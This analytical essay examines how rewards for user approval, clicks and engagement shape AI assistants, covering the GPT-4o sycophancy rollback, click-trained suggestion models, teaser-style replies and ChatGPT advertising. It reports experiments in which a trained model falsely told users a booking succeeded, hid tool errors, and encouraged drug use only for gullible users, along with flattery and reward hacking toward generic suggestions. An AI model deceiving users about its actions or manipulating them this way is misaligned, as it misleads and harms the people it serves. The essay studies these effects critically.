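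OpenAI has since said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results are good, and would add tests for sycophancy. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This target gives OpenAI a motive to reward engagement, but it isn't evidence that the company included daily use in a training reward.

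The company then announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported protests from some of the 0.1% of users who still chose the model every day, a group it estimated at about 100,000 people. That estimate is probably too low because it assumes 100 million daily users, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries report hundreds of millions.

### Data from the users who stay

After a release, the new model's conversations can become the next round's training data. Irvine and colleagues described a plan to do this at Chai, retraining the chatbot and the reward model in turn on the latest conversations. If people who dislike a model stop talking to it, their opinions drop out of the data.

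Suppose 60 of 100 users like a flattering chatbot. If half of the other 40 stop chatting with it and use it only for small practical tasks, approval among those who still chat rises from 60% to 75%, although nobody has changed their mind. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some people who notice sycophancy do withdraw in this way. Nobody seems to have measured whether enough of them withdraw to change what a model learns.

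Users who stay may also change. *PRISM-X* (2026) scored both sides of conversations for sycophancy. When people talked to models, more sycophancy from the model in one turn predicted slightly more from the user in the next, and the effect from user to model was stronger. This happened within single conversations, so it is only weak evidence of what could happen over months.

The best evidence on repeated rounds of training comes from simulated users. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, had small shopping agents attempt 30 tasks a day and retrained them each night on the attempts a judge accepted. In one version, the judge was a separate model that read the user's reaction, and it counted polite remarks from disappointed customers as approval. Three of the five agents trained this way collapsed after training on such misjudged attempts on the first night. Across 97 two-week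 runs, agents with more failed attempts in their training data ended up performing worse (rank correlation −0.81).

A stricter judge, which first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict at all, kept four of five agents close to the best achievable result for two weeks. Their results then declined because so few user reactions were clear enough to learn from. By day 60 they did no better than agents that had judged their own work. These were very small models, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, and a larger one might be less affected by a few misleading training signals.

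### Users who cannot see the tool call

Users' approval is an especially poor guide to the quality of work they can't see. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tries to book a ticket and the booking tool returns an error. The user sees the assistant's messages but not the tool call, and tends to give a bad rating if the assistant mentions the error.

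The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In other cases it acted as though it had never made the call, or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. This differs from tool-call hacking, in which a model makes a call for show, because here the model made a real call and hid the result. Both can earn a reward because whoever gives the reward can't see how the answer depends on the tool.

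Kongsilp found the same weakness, without any lying, in a set of customer-service tasks where customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed anything in the company's database. The judge read the customers' reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it. Reading people's feelings more accurately can't fix this, because their feelings don't reflect information they never had.

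Williams and colleagues also showed that a model can learn to treat a small group of users differently. They simulated therapy-like conversations in which 2% of the users were gullible and tended to reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The trained model encouraged those users and gave the rest sensible advice.

Training can reinforce harmful encouragement even if only 2% of users rate it well. Suppose it earns +1 from these gullible users and −1 from everyone else. A model that gives it to everyone averages −0.96, but a model that can tell the two groups apart can earn good ratings from both by encouraging only the gullible users. Training therefore favours picking up on cues about the user, and the small size of the gullible group does little to protect it.

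Two remedies had mixed results. Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings but taught it to steer people away from booking. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests, which made the model look safer than it was.

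These experiments show that the mechanism works, but they don't measure how common it is. Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated gullible users themselves, and simulated users don't represent real ones well in this respect. In *PRISM-X*, human users were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, while simulated users were more sycophantic.

Finished models do adjust to what they know about a user, though. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that adding a profile of the user raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models it tested, by between 0.3 and 21 percentage points. Adding 32,000 tokens of analytical conversation with no personal details did not raise it. The results suggest that current models can already pick up the kind of cue that Williams and colleagues' model exploited, but they don't show that user feedback caused the adjustment.

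### Would an engaging assistant search more?

No published experiment seems to have trained an assistant on an engagement signal and then counted its searches. The claim that such training encourages needless searching is therefore an inference from what people like to see in an answer.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) collected about 12,000 votes between pairs of answers from assistants that search the web. People tended to prefer answers that were longer and had more citations. In a smaller sample, they favoured irrelevant citations almost as strongly as citations that supported the claim (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). One model won 63.9% of its comparisons when it took in a large amount of search material and 57.6% with a medium amount, but a similar comparison for GPT-4o found no significant difference.

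If a visible search makes approval more likely whether or not it improves the answer, a reward for approval contains a hidden event reward. Let δ be the increase in the chance of approval and w the weight on approval in the total reward. The rule for when to search then becomes

v(p₁ − p₀) + wδ > c

With v = 1, c = 0.05, w = 0.3 and δ = 0.10, searching raises the model's reward if it improves accuracy by more than 2 percentage points, but a search is worth making only if it improves accuracy by more than 5. The designer never decided to reward searching and may not notice that the threshold has dropped.

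There are reasons to doubt that this would happen in practice. *Search Arena* shows only a correlation between citations and votes, and the answers with more citations may have been better in other ways. Searching also makes people wait, which could lower approval. And a model can add citations without searching again, by citing more of the pages it has already retrieved.

Not everyone prefers answers with more citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers judged answers to scientific questions. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase in their diversity raised it by 1.8 points. These judges may have disliked seeing the same few sources repeated. Hou and colleagues also controlled for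 length and for how much distinct material each answer contained, so their result doesn't directly contradict Miroyan and colleagues. But an assistant trained on experts' votes could learn different habits from one trained on the public's.

In at least one direct measurement, training on engagement had the opposite effect on follow-up questions, and Meta's models asked fewer of them. A reward for longer conversations, like Chai's, would be much more likely to encourage them. A launch test based on whether users return each day might also do so, given how strongly HH tended to prolong conversations. The link is more direct when a company trains suggested questions on clicks, because the click itself is rewarded.

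### What hired raters miss

Companies still have good reasons to want feedback from users. The usual alternative is to pay people who didn't ask the question to compare answers under written guidelines. Miroyan and colleagues point out that only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they meant by it. When three experts judged 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, excluding ties. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness by users or experts, but some must come from knowledge the experts lacked. In one example, a user asking about sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's more recent coverage to one that relied on Wikipedia.

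Meta's helpfulness score came from a model trained on the choices of hired raters. If users and raters disagree about what a good reply is, a model that moves towards users' preferences will score lower even where the users are right. This doesn't justify the endless goodbyes, but it might explain some of the 0.25 drop.

Warmth can be helpful. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, studied replies to people asking for moral advice. Replies that counted as more socially sycophantic also scored higher on receptiveness, a way of engaging with other people's views that is known to improve conversations across disagreement. Penalizing everything that looks like flattery could therefore make an assistant worse at talking to someone who is upset or mistaken. Some of Meta's large gains in relationship support may reflect this legitimate improvement, but counting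 hearts can't distinguish it from empty cheerfulness.

Users' feedback is most useful when it is specific or follows from a result they can see. A developer can learn what to fix from a comment such as "that's the wrong size", but not from a heart reaction. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) describes agents that made better recommendations by learning from purchases and from the instructions customers gave during the conversation. *Feedback by Design* found that people gave more feedback, and more specific feedback, when the interface helped them check the chatbot's reasoning.

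Ordinary users were also the ones who noticed the flattery in the GPT-4o update. When one user mockingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, the chatbot replied that it had potential. The ratings and the A/B test had favoured the update, but users began complaining as soon as OpenAI released it to everyone on a Friday, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it.

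## How rewards for queries and clicks steer what users ask

An assistant's influence on what users ask next is harder to notice than GPT-4o's flattery, which users noticed because it was on the screen. An assistant can rewrite a user's question before sending it to a search engine, suggest the next question, or end a reply in a way that draws another message. Each of these is often helpful, but it becomes query steering when it produces a rewarded event, such as a query or a click, instead of serving the user's purpose.

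Search engines faced this problem long before chatbots did.

### The fault that raised Bing's numbers

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng et al., 2012) describes an A/B test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave some users very poor results. In that group, distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. The bug looked like a great success because Bing's executives had set two main long-term goals, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search.

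People who don't find what they want rephrase their query, and each attempt adds to the number of queries. They also click on more ads, because the ads look better beside bad results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, which brings in more money until customers go elsewhere.

They break the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

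A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. In an A/B test the company decides how many users see each version, so a change can affect the total number of queries only through sessions per user and queries per session. Suppose a user makes 20 queries a month, 2 in each of 10 sessions. Her total would rise to 22 if an improvement brought her back for an eleventh session, but also if a fault forced her to make an average of 2.2 queries per session.

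Kohavi and colleagues recommend judging changes to a search engine by sessions per user, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often. They want queries per session to fall, but only if people still complete their tasks, since a fall can also mean that people gave up. Kohavi, Tang and Xu explain in *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter of their later book, that Bing went on to weigh revenue against several measures of users' experience, including sessions per user.

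Sessions per user has one main weakness, which is that it rarely changes. Kohavi reports in *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* that the effect of Bing experiments on it is typically about zero, with a standard deviation of 0.25%. He would treat a 2% improvement as a probable error because it is eight standard deviations from zero. Experimenters therefore need another metric to judge most changes.

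It also suits a search engine better than a chatbot. People usually search because they already have something to find out, and they can easily switch to a rival. They may return to a chatbot because it flatters them, as users did with the GPT-4o candidate that won OpenAI's launch test.

### Harm that arrives after the test ends

A short test can miss customers who leave later. A company can look for these departures by keeping a small, random comparison group of users on the old version for months while everyone else moves to the new one.

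Suppose a change immediately raises queries per session by 10% but reduces the number of sessions by 2% each month. A two-week test would show a gain of nearly 10%. After five months, total queries would be 1.10 × 0.98⁵, or about 99.4% of the comparison group's, and still falling. Comparing the groups over several months also shows whether a gain was due to novelty, in which case the two groups would drift back together as people got used to the change.

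Kohavi and colleagues found that for several of Bing's key measures, the uncertainty in the estimated effect did not shrink as a test went on. They also warn against reading much into the first few days, when a cumulative result often seems to be climbing for purely statistical reasons. A long test also keeps any real improvement from the comparison group for months.

### Rewriting the question

An assistant that searches the web has to turn a conversation into a query. If someone has been discussing a blood-pressure medicine and asks "is it safe with ibuprofen?", a good query names the medicine. *What to Edit Next* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes similar software in Alibaba's Qwen App, which adds relevant context from earlier in the conversation to picture-editing requests. For example, "make it bigger" might become "make the dog bigger".

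An assistant can help users by rewording their questions into search queries that keep the meaning but work better. If someone asked whether their phone needed a new battery and the assistant searched for the best new phones because shopping results attract more clicks, it would be steering them. Showing users the query would help them catch this, since they can judge whether it matches their question more easily than they can judge the results.

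A reward for each query creates a less visible problem, which resembles the Bing fault. Suppose a precise query finds the answer 80% of the time and a vague one 40% of the time. A model that searches until it succeeds will need an average of 1.25 precise queries or 2.5 vague ones. With a bonus of 0.10 per query, it earns an average of 0.25 for vague queries and 0.125 for precise ones, although both lead to the same right answer. A penalty of 0.05 per search would halve the difference without removing it. *ReZero* rewards every search after the first, which creates the same incentive because a model has less reason to search again if its first query works.

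Nobody seems to have reported a deployed assistant that learned to write worse queries in this way. The evidence on suggested questions is much better because several companies have published how they use clicks to train their suggestions.

### How Qwen App learned what people click

After Qwen App produces a picture, it suggests three further edits that the user can tap to choose. Zhang and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model, without click data, to imitate suggestions that Google's Gemini 3 Flash had written. Those suggestions were limited by a table, checked by human reviewers, of which kinds of edit could sensibly follow which.

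They then collected 663,926 requests in which a user had clicked a suggestion. Clicks depend partly on position, because people see the top suggestion first and may not read the rest. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared each clicked suggestion only with the unclicked ones above it, which the user had probably seen and passed over. They discarded cases where the user clicked the top suggestion, because there was nothing above it to compare. After this and other filtering, they had 173,071 pairs.

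With equal amounts of data, this rule raised a small reward model's accuracy at picking the clicked suggestion from 61.9% to 69.0%. But the rule favours suggestions lower on the screen, because the top suggestion can only lose a comparison and the bottom one can only win. This is harmless only if the suggestions are shown in random order. Zhang and colleagues describe no correction for novelty, so the reward model may also have learned to favour suggestions that people tried once out of curiosity.

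In the next stage, the model wrote eight sets of suggestions for each picture, and GRPO reinforced the higher-scoring sets. The reward combined predicted appeal to users with four other scores, for correct format, short wording, variety within the set, and staying close to what the imitation-trained model would write. Zhang and colleagues converted each score to a group-relative advantage before adding them up, so that a score with a large numerical range wouldn't dominate the total.

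### One suggestion for every picture

The four extra scores were necessary. When Zhang and colleagues trained a version on predicted clicks alone, its score rose steadily for 160 steps. But by then it was suggesting essentially the same generic edit for nearly every picture, with 99.9% of its suggestions reused across images.

People rarely ask for generic edits that would suit any picture, but they readily click on suggestions for them. Such edits made up only 3.8% of 100,000 follow-up requests from real conversations. Compared with a fixed pool of stock suggestions, generic suggestions won 55.2% of click comparisons, and suggestions about a particular object in the picture won 56.7%. Because these rates are so close, a model rewarded for clicks only has to find one phrase that appeals to most people, without looking at the picture.

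ByteDance found a similar preference at Cici, its chatbot. In *From Clicks to Preference*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on 950,000 pairs, leaving out clicks on the first suggestion to reduce the effect of position. "Make it more engaging" scored well as a follow-up to a request for ten questions about computers, to a definition of honesty for six-year-olds, and to an oath in Tagalog. "Make it more specific" scored 2.34, while "make it more concrete" scored 1.22. Yin and colleagues point out that these quirks reflect real patterns in what people click. Meta's chatbot also got more hearts for farewells.

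The reward model was also less reliable when judging suggestions from a model trained on the suggestions it had rated highest. It picked the clicked suggestion 59.0% of the time in that case, compared with 67.7% on ordinary data and 50% for guessing.

Baidu saw something similar on a larger scale. In *From Prompting to Alignment*, Min, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a model that predicts clicks to train three kinds of suggestion in Baidu's AI assistant. The model took each suggestion's position as an input. It predicted that clicks on suggested questions would rise by 120%, but they rose by 63% in a seven-day live test. It predicted gains of 56% and 78% for the other two kinds, and the actual gains were 24% and 42%. Training also made the suggestions longer and more alike, until Min and colleagues filtered out near-duplicates and matched the lengths of the examples.

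These are still large gains, and clicks do contain information about what helps. At Cici, human reviewers counted the useful suggestions in each set of three. The final model's sets had on average 0.80 more useful suggestions than those of the original system, which relied on instructions alone. Without the click-based reward the gain was 0.44, so clicks accounted for nearly half of the full gain. When training kept the click-based reward but dropped the score for staying close to the earlier model, the gain was only 0.40, partly because the model sometimes exploited the reward with badly formatted text. Clicks seem useful as one part of a reward, as long as other parts keep the model close to sensible suggestions.

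### More clicks and fewer pictures kept

Zhang and colleagues tested each version on millions of users for 14 days. They measured clicks and also how often people kept the edited picture, which is much closer to what people want from an image editor. The table shows the change from an untrained version of the same model that worked from instructions.

| Version | Clicks on suggestions | Pictures kept | Turns per user |
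|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | +25.3% | +13.7% | +33.6% |
| Imitation, then clicks and the four other scores | +33.5% | +7.5% | +32.6% |
| The same, with a check against the picture | +32.7% | +16.3% | +39.9% |

Compared with imitation alone, adding the click reward raised the click rate by 6.5% but lowered the rate of kept pictures by 5.5%. A company that looked only at clicks would have released the worst of the three trained versions. Experts who rated suggestions without knowing which model wrote them also preferred the click-trained version to the imitation-trained one, so relying on their ratings would have led to a similar mistake.

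Impossible or pointless edits, such as removing a hat from someone who isn't wearing one, rose from 3.0% of suggestions to 3.7% after click training. That increase is too small to explain much of the fall in kept pictures unless people were especially likely to click on those edits, so the click-trained suggestions were probably also less useful in ways this check didn't measure.

The last version added a sixth score from a separate model that inspected the picture. The model first listed what was in the picture, before reading any suggestions, so that a suggestion about a hat wouldn't lead it to list a hat that wasn't there. It then checked whether everything the edit needed was present and whether the change had already been made. Adding this score, which wasn't based on clicks, cut impossible or pointless edits to 0.9% and raised the rate of kept pictures by 8.2% over the click-trained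 version, with almost no loss of clicks.

The rise in turns per user is harder to judge, for the same reason as Bing's extra queries. People may have been enjoying themselves or may have needed more attempts to get a picture they liked. The answer depends on what the "take-away rate" is a share of, which Zhang and colleagues don't say. If it is the share of pictures that people keep, and each turn produces one picture, people kept about 63% more pictures each. If it is the share of users who keep anything, there were about 20% more turns for each user who did.

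Clicks alone don't distinguish a helpful suggestion from a steering one, because people click on both. A better sign is what happens afterwards, such as whether users keep the picture or finish the task sooner. For the Cici and Baidu live tests, the papers report only clicks. Min and colleagues took an upward trend in clicks over seven days as a sign that users' experience was improving too. Kohavi and colleagues warn against this kind of inference from early trends. None of the three papers reports a comparison group that ran for months. The incentive to rely on clicks is even stronger if advertisers pay for some suggestions.

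### Replies that hold something back

An assistant's reply can also prompt the user to send another message. In March 2026, ChatGPT users complained that its answers had begun to end like clickbait. MediaCat UK describes a reply about the wolf cut, a shaggy haircut, that ended by mentioning a mistake stylists make that could ruin it, without saying what the mistake was. Another reply offered to reveal a life-changing trick that would take three minutes.

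Offering further help after a complete answer is different from withholding part of the answer. If a reply explains a haircut fully and then offers to write a note for the stylist, the user knows what the offer is and loses nothing by ignoring it. The wolf-cut reply left out something the user plainly needed. If the mistake was real, it belonged in the answer, and if it wasn't, the ending was misleading. Splitting an answer across two messages doubles the message count without helping the user more, much as bad results increased the number of queries on Bing.

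OpenAI launched GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March with a post, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), that promised smoother conversations. By mid-March it had released an update to reduce what it called "teaser-style phrasing", according to TechRound's *ChatGPT Has Been Flattering You And It Could Be Costing Your Business*. The examples in the release notes included "You'll never believe…" and "If you want…", though the second could just as easily begin an ordinary offer of help.

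The best available evidence suggests that teasers come from system prompts, the hidden instructions that a company places before the user's first message, rather than from training on engagement. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a blog post from the same month, tested models without a system prompt. A question about how to rake a yard had often produced teasers on the ChatGPT website. Without a system prompt, GPT-5 models gave none in 450 attempts at that question, and eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave none in 864 answers to a wider range of questions.

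The same models made ordinary offers of extra help in anywhere from 6% of answers (Gemini 3 Flash) to 71% (GPT-5.4 mini). A count that combined these offers with teasers would have made GPT-5.4 mini look the worst, even though it produced no teasers.

The post also says that the teasers seemed to appear in several ChatGPT models at once and to disappear from all of them together. A change in shared instructions would explain this more easily than separate training runs would. The post calls the evidence on timing speculative, because it is based on when people began to complain. The test also didn't run the same models with the suspect instructions, which would have been the most informative comparison. As the post concedes, training could have made the models prone to writing teasers only when given those instructions.

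If the system prompt was the cause, OpenAI need not have rewarded teasers in training. Someone there may have written an instruction to keep conversations flowing without foreseeing the result. A company can also A/B test its instructions, and if it keeps the wording that gets the most messages, it selects for teasers without changing the model. No public evidence shows that OpenAI did this. Instructions are much quicker to fix than training. The post's writer could still produce a teaser on 16 March but not on the 17th.

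### Making users easier to please

The discussion so far has treated what users want as fixed, with the system finding ways to get clicks or messages from them. A system could also get more reward by changing what users want. The research on this relies on simulations and is mostly about recommender systems, which choose the articles or videos in a feed.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its score by predicting clicks better or by making its audience easier to predict. For example, inflammatory articles might drive away moderate readers or make the remaining readers more interested in similar articles.

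An incentive like this can exist without having any effect. If training rewards only the next click, it doesn't account for how today's article affects the user's tastes next month. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, and they show how an apparently harmless change can reveal it. In one of their tests, a program repeatedly chooses between two moves. One earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. A program trained only on the current round should always choose that move, and with ordinary training it did.

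They then trained many such programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. The reward for each move stayed the same, but the programs now often learned to give up the half point. Those that had happened to do so earlier were collecting the delayed benefit when the scores were compared, so the selection step copied them.

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site in which seeing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic. Adding the selection step made predictions more accurate and also changed readers' interests faster and further. Moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier actions, worked in the simple tests but not on the news site.

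A company is in a similar position to the simulation if it trains its suggestions on immediate clicks and then chooses releases by how much people use the product over a month. The parallel is only suggestive, because a company makes far fewer selections than the simulation did. But it means a system trained on short-term rewards won't necessarily optimize only for the short term.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) examine recommenders trained directly on long-term engagement, where the incentive is explicit. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because there is more content for them, so such a system can gain by moving people towards those tastes.

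People's tastes also change on their own, so Carroll and colleagues needed something to compare the changes with. They propose the "natural" shift, meaning how a person's preferences would have developed with a recommender that chose items at random. Their measure adds up, over time,

r(xₜ, uₜ) − r(xₜ, uₜ*)

where xₜ is the item the person chose at time t, uₜ is their preferences under the real recommender, uₜ* is the preferences they would have had naturally, and r is how engaging the item is to someone with those preferences. If an article scores 0.9 by a reader's present tastes but would have scored 0.3 by their natural ones, it adds 0.6. A high total means that people like what they are getting mainly because the system has changed them.

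In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the recommender trained on long-term engagement pushed nearly everyone's preferences to the same spot, and one trained on immediate engagement did so less strongly. With random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. Carroll and colleagues say that nobody has yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs in practice. They also accept that their measure will flag some harmless changes, such as when someone takes up photography because of a good recommendation and is delighted with it.

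To show that an assistant's suggestions had changed what people want, a company would need to randomly assign users to suggestions trained on clicks or suggestions never trained on clicks, and keep them in those groups for months. It would then need to turn the suggestions off for both groups and compare what people ask for, because with suggestions on it would only be measuring what they click. A difference between the groups would show influence but not necessarily harm, since one group might have learned more about what the assistant can do. The case for harm would be stronger if people's requests had moved towards whatever earned the most clicks while they kept or used less of what the assistant gave them.

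Qwen App already has much of what such a test requires. Zhang and colleagues kept each user on one version throughout, ran versions trained with and without clicks at the same time, and could classify requests as generic or specific to the picture. If generic edits rose well above 3.8% of requests among people who had used click-trained suggestions for months, and stayed there after the suggestions were removed, that would be the first real evidence of this effect in an assistant.

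## Advertising, paid clicks and what companies promise

The companies that trained suggestions on clicks treated a click as a sign of what people like. When an advertiser pays for a click, the company also earns money from it, whether or not it helped the user. The largest case so far is ChatGPT, which began showing ads in the United States in February 2026. By October it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. ChatGPT shows the ads below its answers, and only to people on the Free plan or Go, a cheap subscription.

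### Who earns what from each event

At first, advertisers in ChatGPT paid per impression, or each time an ad appeared on screen. Digiday's *OpenAI turns on cost-per-click ads inside ChatGPT* reported in April that the price of a thousand impressions had fallen from $60 to as little as $25 within ten weeks. By then OpenAI had also begun to sell ads per click, with bids between $3 and $5. OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, still recommends starting with a maximum bid in that range. OpenAI also offers campaigns that aim for purchases, but advertisers who choose click billing for these pay per click, not per sale.

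At $25 per thousand impressions, OpenAI earns 2.5 cents from each one, so a $3 click earns the same as 120 impressions. Advertisers can pay less for a click than their maximum bid. In AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*, Asad Awan, who leads OpenAI's ads product, compares the pricing to a second-price auction, in which the winner pays what the runner-up bid.

Awan argues in Digiday's *‘Maybe ChatGPT is a different kind of a place’* that charging per click gives OpenAI a reason to show relevant ads, because it bears the risk of showing irrelevant ones. This is better than charging per impression, which earns OpenAI money even from ads nobody wants, but OpenAI still earns money when people click an ad that then disappoints them. By the end of August, most campaigns were bidding per click or for an outcome such as a sale, and ads were earning revenue at a rate of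 $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

Companies can also earn money directly from searches. A developer who builds a product on another company's model may pay a fee for each web search. At the price Xie and colleagues used, $5 per thousand, a search costs half a cent, and 600 searches bring in as much as one $3 click. If the company that trains the model also collects the fee, it earns a little from a needless search in a developer's product but loses money on one in its own free app. Developers see the bill, though, and can limit searches or change supplier.

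OpenAI is testing an ad format tied to a tool call. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a separate page for users, describes an ad that appears while ChatGPT generates an image and disappears when the image is ready. Every image request then creates a chance to show an ad, which gives OpenAI a reason to encourage such requests, though there is no evidence that it has done so.

### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

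A separate language model, which OpenAI calls the orchestrator, reads the conversation and writes search queries for ads. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* gives the example of a user who asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and then about a shoe brand's new products. The orchestrator might search for shoes suitable for hiking, although the user never connected the two. Other software filters and scores the ads these searches return, and the highest-scoring ones go to auction.

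Awan told AdExchanger that the orchestrator puts value to the user first and value to the advertiser second, and that a more relevant ad can beat a higher bid. OpenAI's engineers describe finding no suitable ad as "an ordinary, successful outcome". That is the right principle, but as with Cursor's Tab, how often a model shows nothing depends on the reward it gets in training for showing nothing.

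OpenAI's ads system also predicts clicks and purchases, so it could favour ads that attract clicks without being useful, as Qwen App's suggestions did. If the system is as separate from the chat model as OpenAI says, this would make the ads worse without changing the answers.

### Do ads reward longer conversations?

PYMNTS's *83% of ChatGPT Ad Triggers Don’t Exist in Traditional Search* (June 2026) reported figures from Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic. Leading advertisers' ads appeared a median of 7 to 8 turns into a conversation, and three weeks later the same brands' ads appeared a median of 14 to 22 turns in. Similarweb also found that 46% of users who began with no commercial intent showed signs of wanting to buy something before the conversation ended.

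If ads appear late and people become readier to buy as they talk, a company that sells ads could earn more by prolonging conversations. This is an inference from how the ads make money, and nobody has shown that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to prolong conversations. OpenAI says its system is meant to avoid showing an ad before the user's goal is clear, which could also explain the later ads. Better timing would move ads to later turns even if conversations stayed the same length.

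The figures also may not describe ChatGPT's ads in general. Eight of the ten largest advertisers sold business software or productivity tools, which people may discuss at unusual length. *ChatGPT users come ready to buy*, from the marketing newsletter Stacked Marketer, describes an early sample of over 1,500 prompts in which most ads appeared after the first prompt of a conversation. Both findings could be true if the testers behind that sample mostly sent single prompts and Similarweb followed real conversations.

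Longer conversations also cost money. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, cites estimates from a working paper discussed below that ads bring in about $1 a year per free user, while running the model for that user costs about $5. On average, then, an extra message loses OpenAI money. It could still be profitable in a conversation close to a purchase, or if OpenAI expects ads to become much more valuable. The same estimates put OpenAI's projections for 2030 at about $40 per free user.

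Usage data doesn't show people spending longer in ChatGPT. Daily time per active user fell from 25.2 to 20.6 minutes between 2 March and 11 May, according to figures from the analytics company Apptopia, cited in Digiday's *Why OpenAI's ad business is still a work in progress*. But that period ended before Similarweb's figures for June, and many things other than ads affect how long people use an app.

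OpenAI's rules also keep ads out of many of the conversations that would be easiest to prolong. Its *Ad policies* lists grief, loneliness and relationship distress as sensitive contexts. Relationship support was one of the uses in which Meta's training on hearts had the largest effect. If OpenAI applies its rules well, it has less to gain from users' attachment in these conversations, at least through ads shown in them.

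### What the ads are worth to shops

The best evidence on how well the ads work comes from *Can Advertising Fund Free AI?*, an October 2026 working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze. They used traffic and sales records from online shops, covering nearly 10 billion visits over 60 weeks. Search Engine Journal reports that in American traffic, a visit from a ChatGPT ad brought in $0.89 on average, compared with $2.45 for a visit from a paid Google search ad. The ChatGPT visits ended in a purchase 0.37% of the time, compared with 1.17% for the search visits.

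Kaiser and Schulze then estimated what a ChatGPT click would have to cost to give advertisers the same return. The median price of a search click in their American cost data was $0.72, so the equivalent price is

0.72 × 0.89 / 2.45 ≈ $0.26

The largest publicly known ChatGPT ad account paid $1.72 per click. At that price, a dollar spent on ChatGPT ads brings in about $0.52 in sales, compared with $3.40 for a dollar spent on search ads.

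These figures are less precise than they look. The paid comparison uses data from 102 shops, and one of them accounted for 66% of purchases from ChatGPT ads. The equivalent price could be from $0.05 to $0.57, depending on which advertisers the calculation includes. The $1.72 comes from a single account's spending over 15 days. Even so, the direction is fairly clear, because 84 of the 87 advertisers that bought both kinds of ad earned less per visit from ChatGPT.

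Of the 87 advertisers, 73 made no sales from their ChatGPT ads, despite receiving 18,726 visits between them. At paid search's average rate, that many visits would have produced about 219 sales. Clicks are evidently a poor proxy for purchases here, though somewhat better than the records suggest. The records count only the last click before each visit, so if someone discovered a product through ChatGPT and later bought it through a Google ad, Google would get the credit.

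Kaiser and Schulze call their comparison "descriptive rather than causal", as Southern (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Ads Vs. Google Search Ads*. Advertisers chose where to spend their money, and the people who clicked may have been at different stages of deciding. OpenAI has reported that one online shop earned three times what it spent over 28 days, but companies naturally choose good examples to publish.

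### Did ads make ChatGPT less useful?

The same paper looks for harm to ChatGPT itself, using unpaid referrals as a proxy. An unpaid referral is a visit from someone who followed an ordinary link in a ChatGPT answer. Kaiser and Schulze compared these visits to 1,898 shops with unpaid visits from Google to the same shops. They then compared the European Union, where ads began two days after the data ended, with countries where ads had already started.

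Suppose that after ads began in Canada, ChatGPT's referrals relative to Google's rose by 4% there and by 10% in the European Union. The estimated effect of the ads would be 1.04 / 1.10 − 1, or about −5.5%. Comparing with Google removes the effect of anything that changes all of a shop's traffic, such as a sale, and comparing with the European Union removes the effect of changes that affect ChatGPT everywhere.

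Over the first 13 weeks, the estimated fall was 5.9%, with a range from a fall of 12.6% to a rise of 1.2%. After adjusting for faster adoption of ChatGPT in North America than in Europe, the estimated falls were 7.2% to 8.4%, and the ranges around these estimates exclude zero. Kaiser and Schulze summarize the effect as a fall of 6% to 8%.

The method assumes that referrals would have changed in the same way in both places if OpenAI had not introduced ads. Four of the five groups of countries failed a test of this assumption for the period before ads began. A test of all the groups together showed no clear difference, but when Kaiser and Schulze simulated 100 launches without ads, the combined test wrongly indicated a difference in 49 of them. Because the test is so unreliable, it is hard to rule out that the countries were already diverging.

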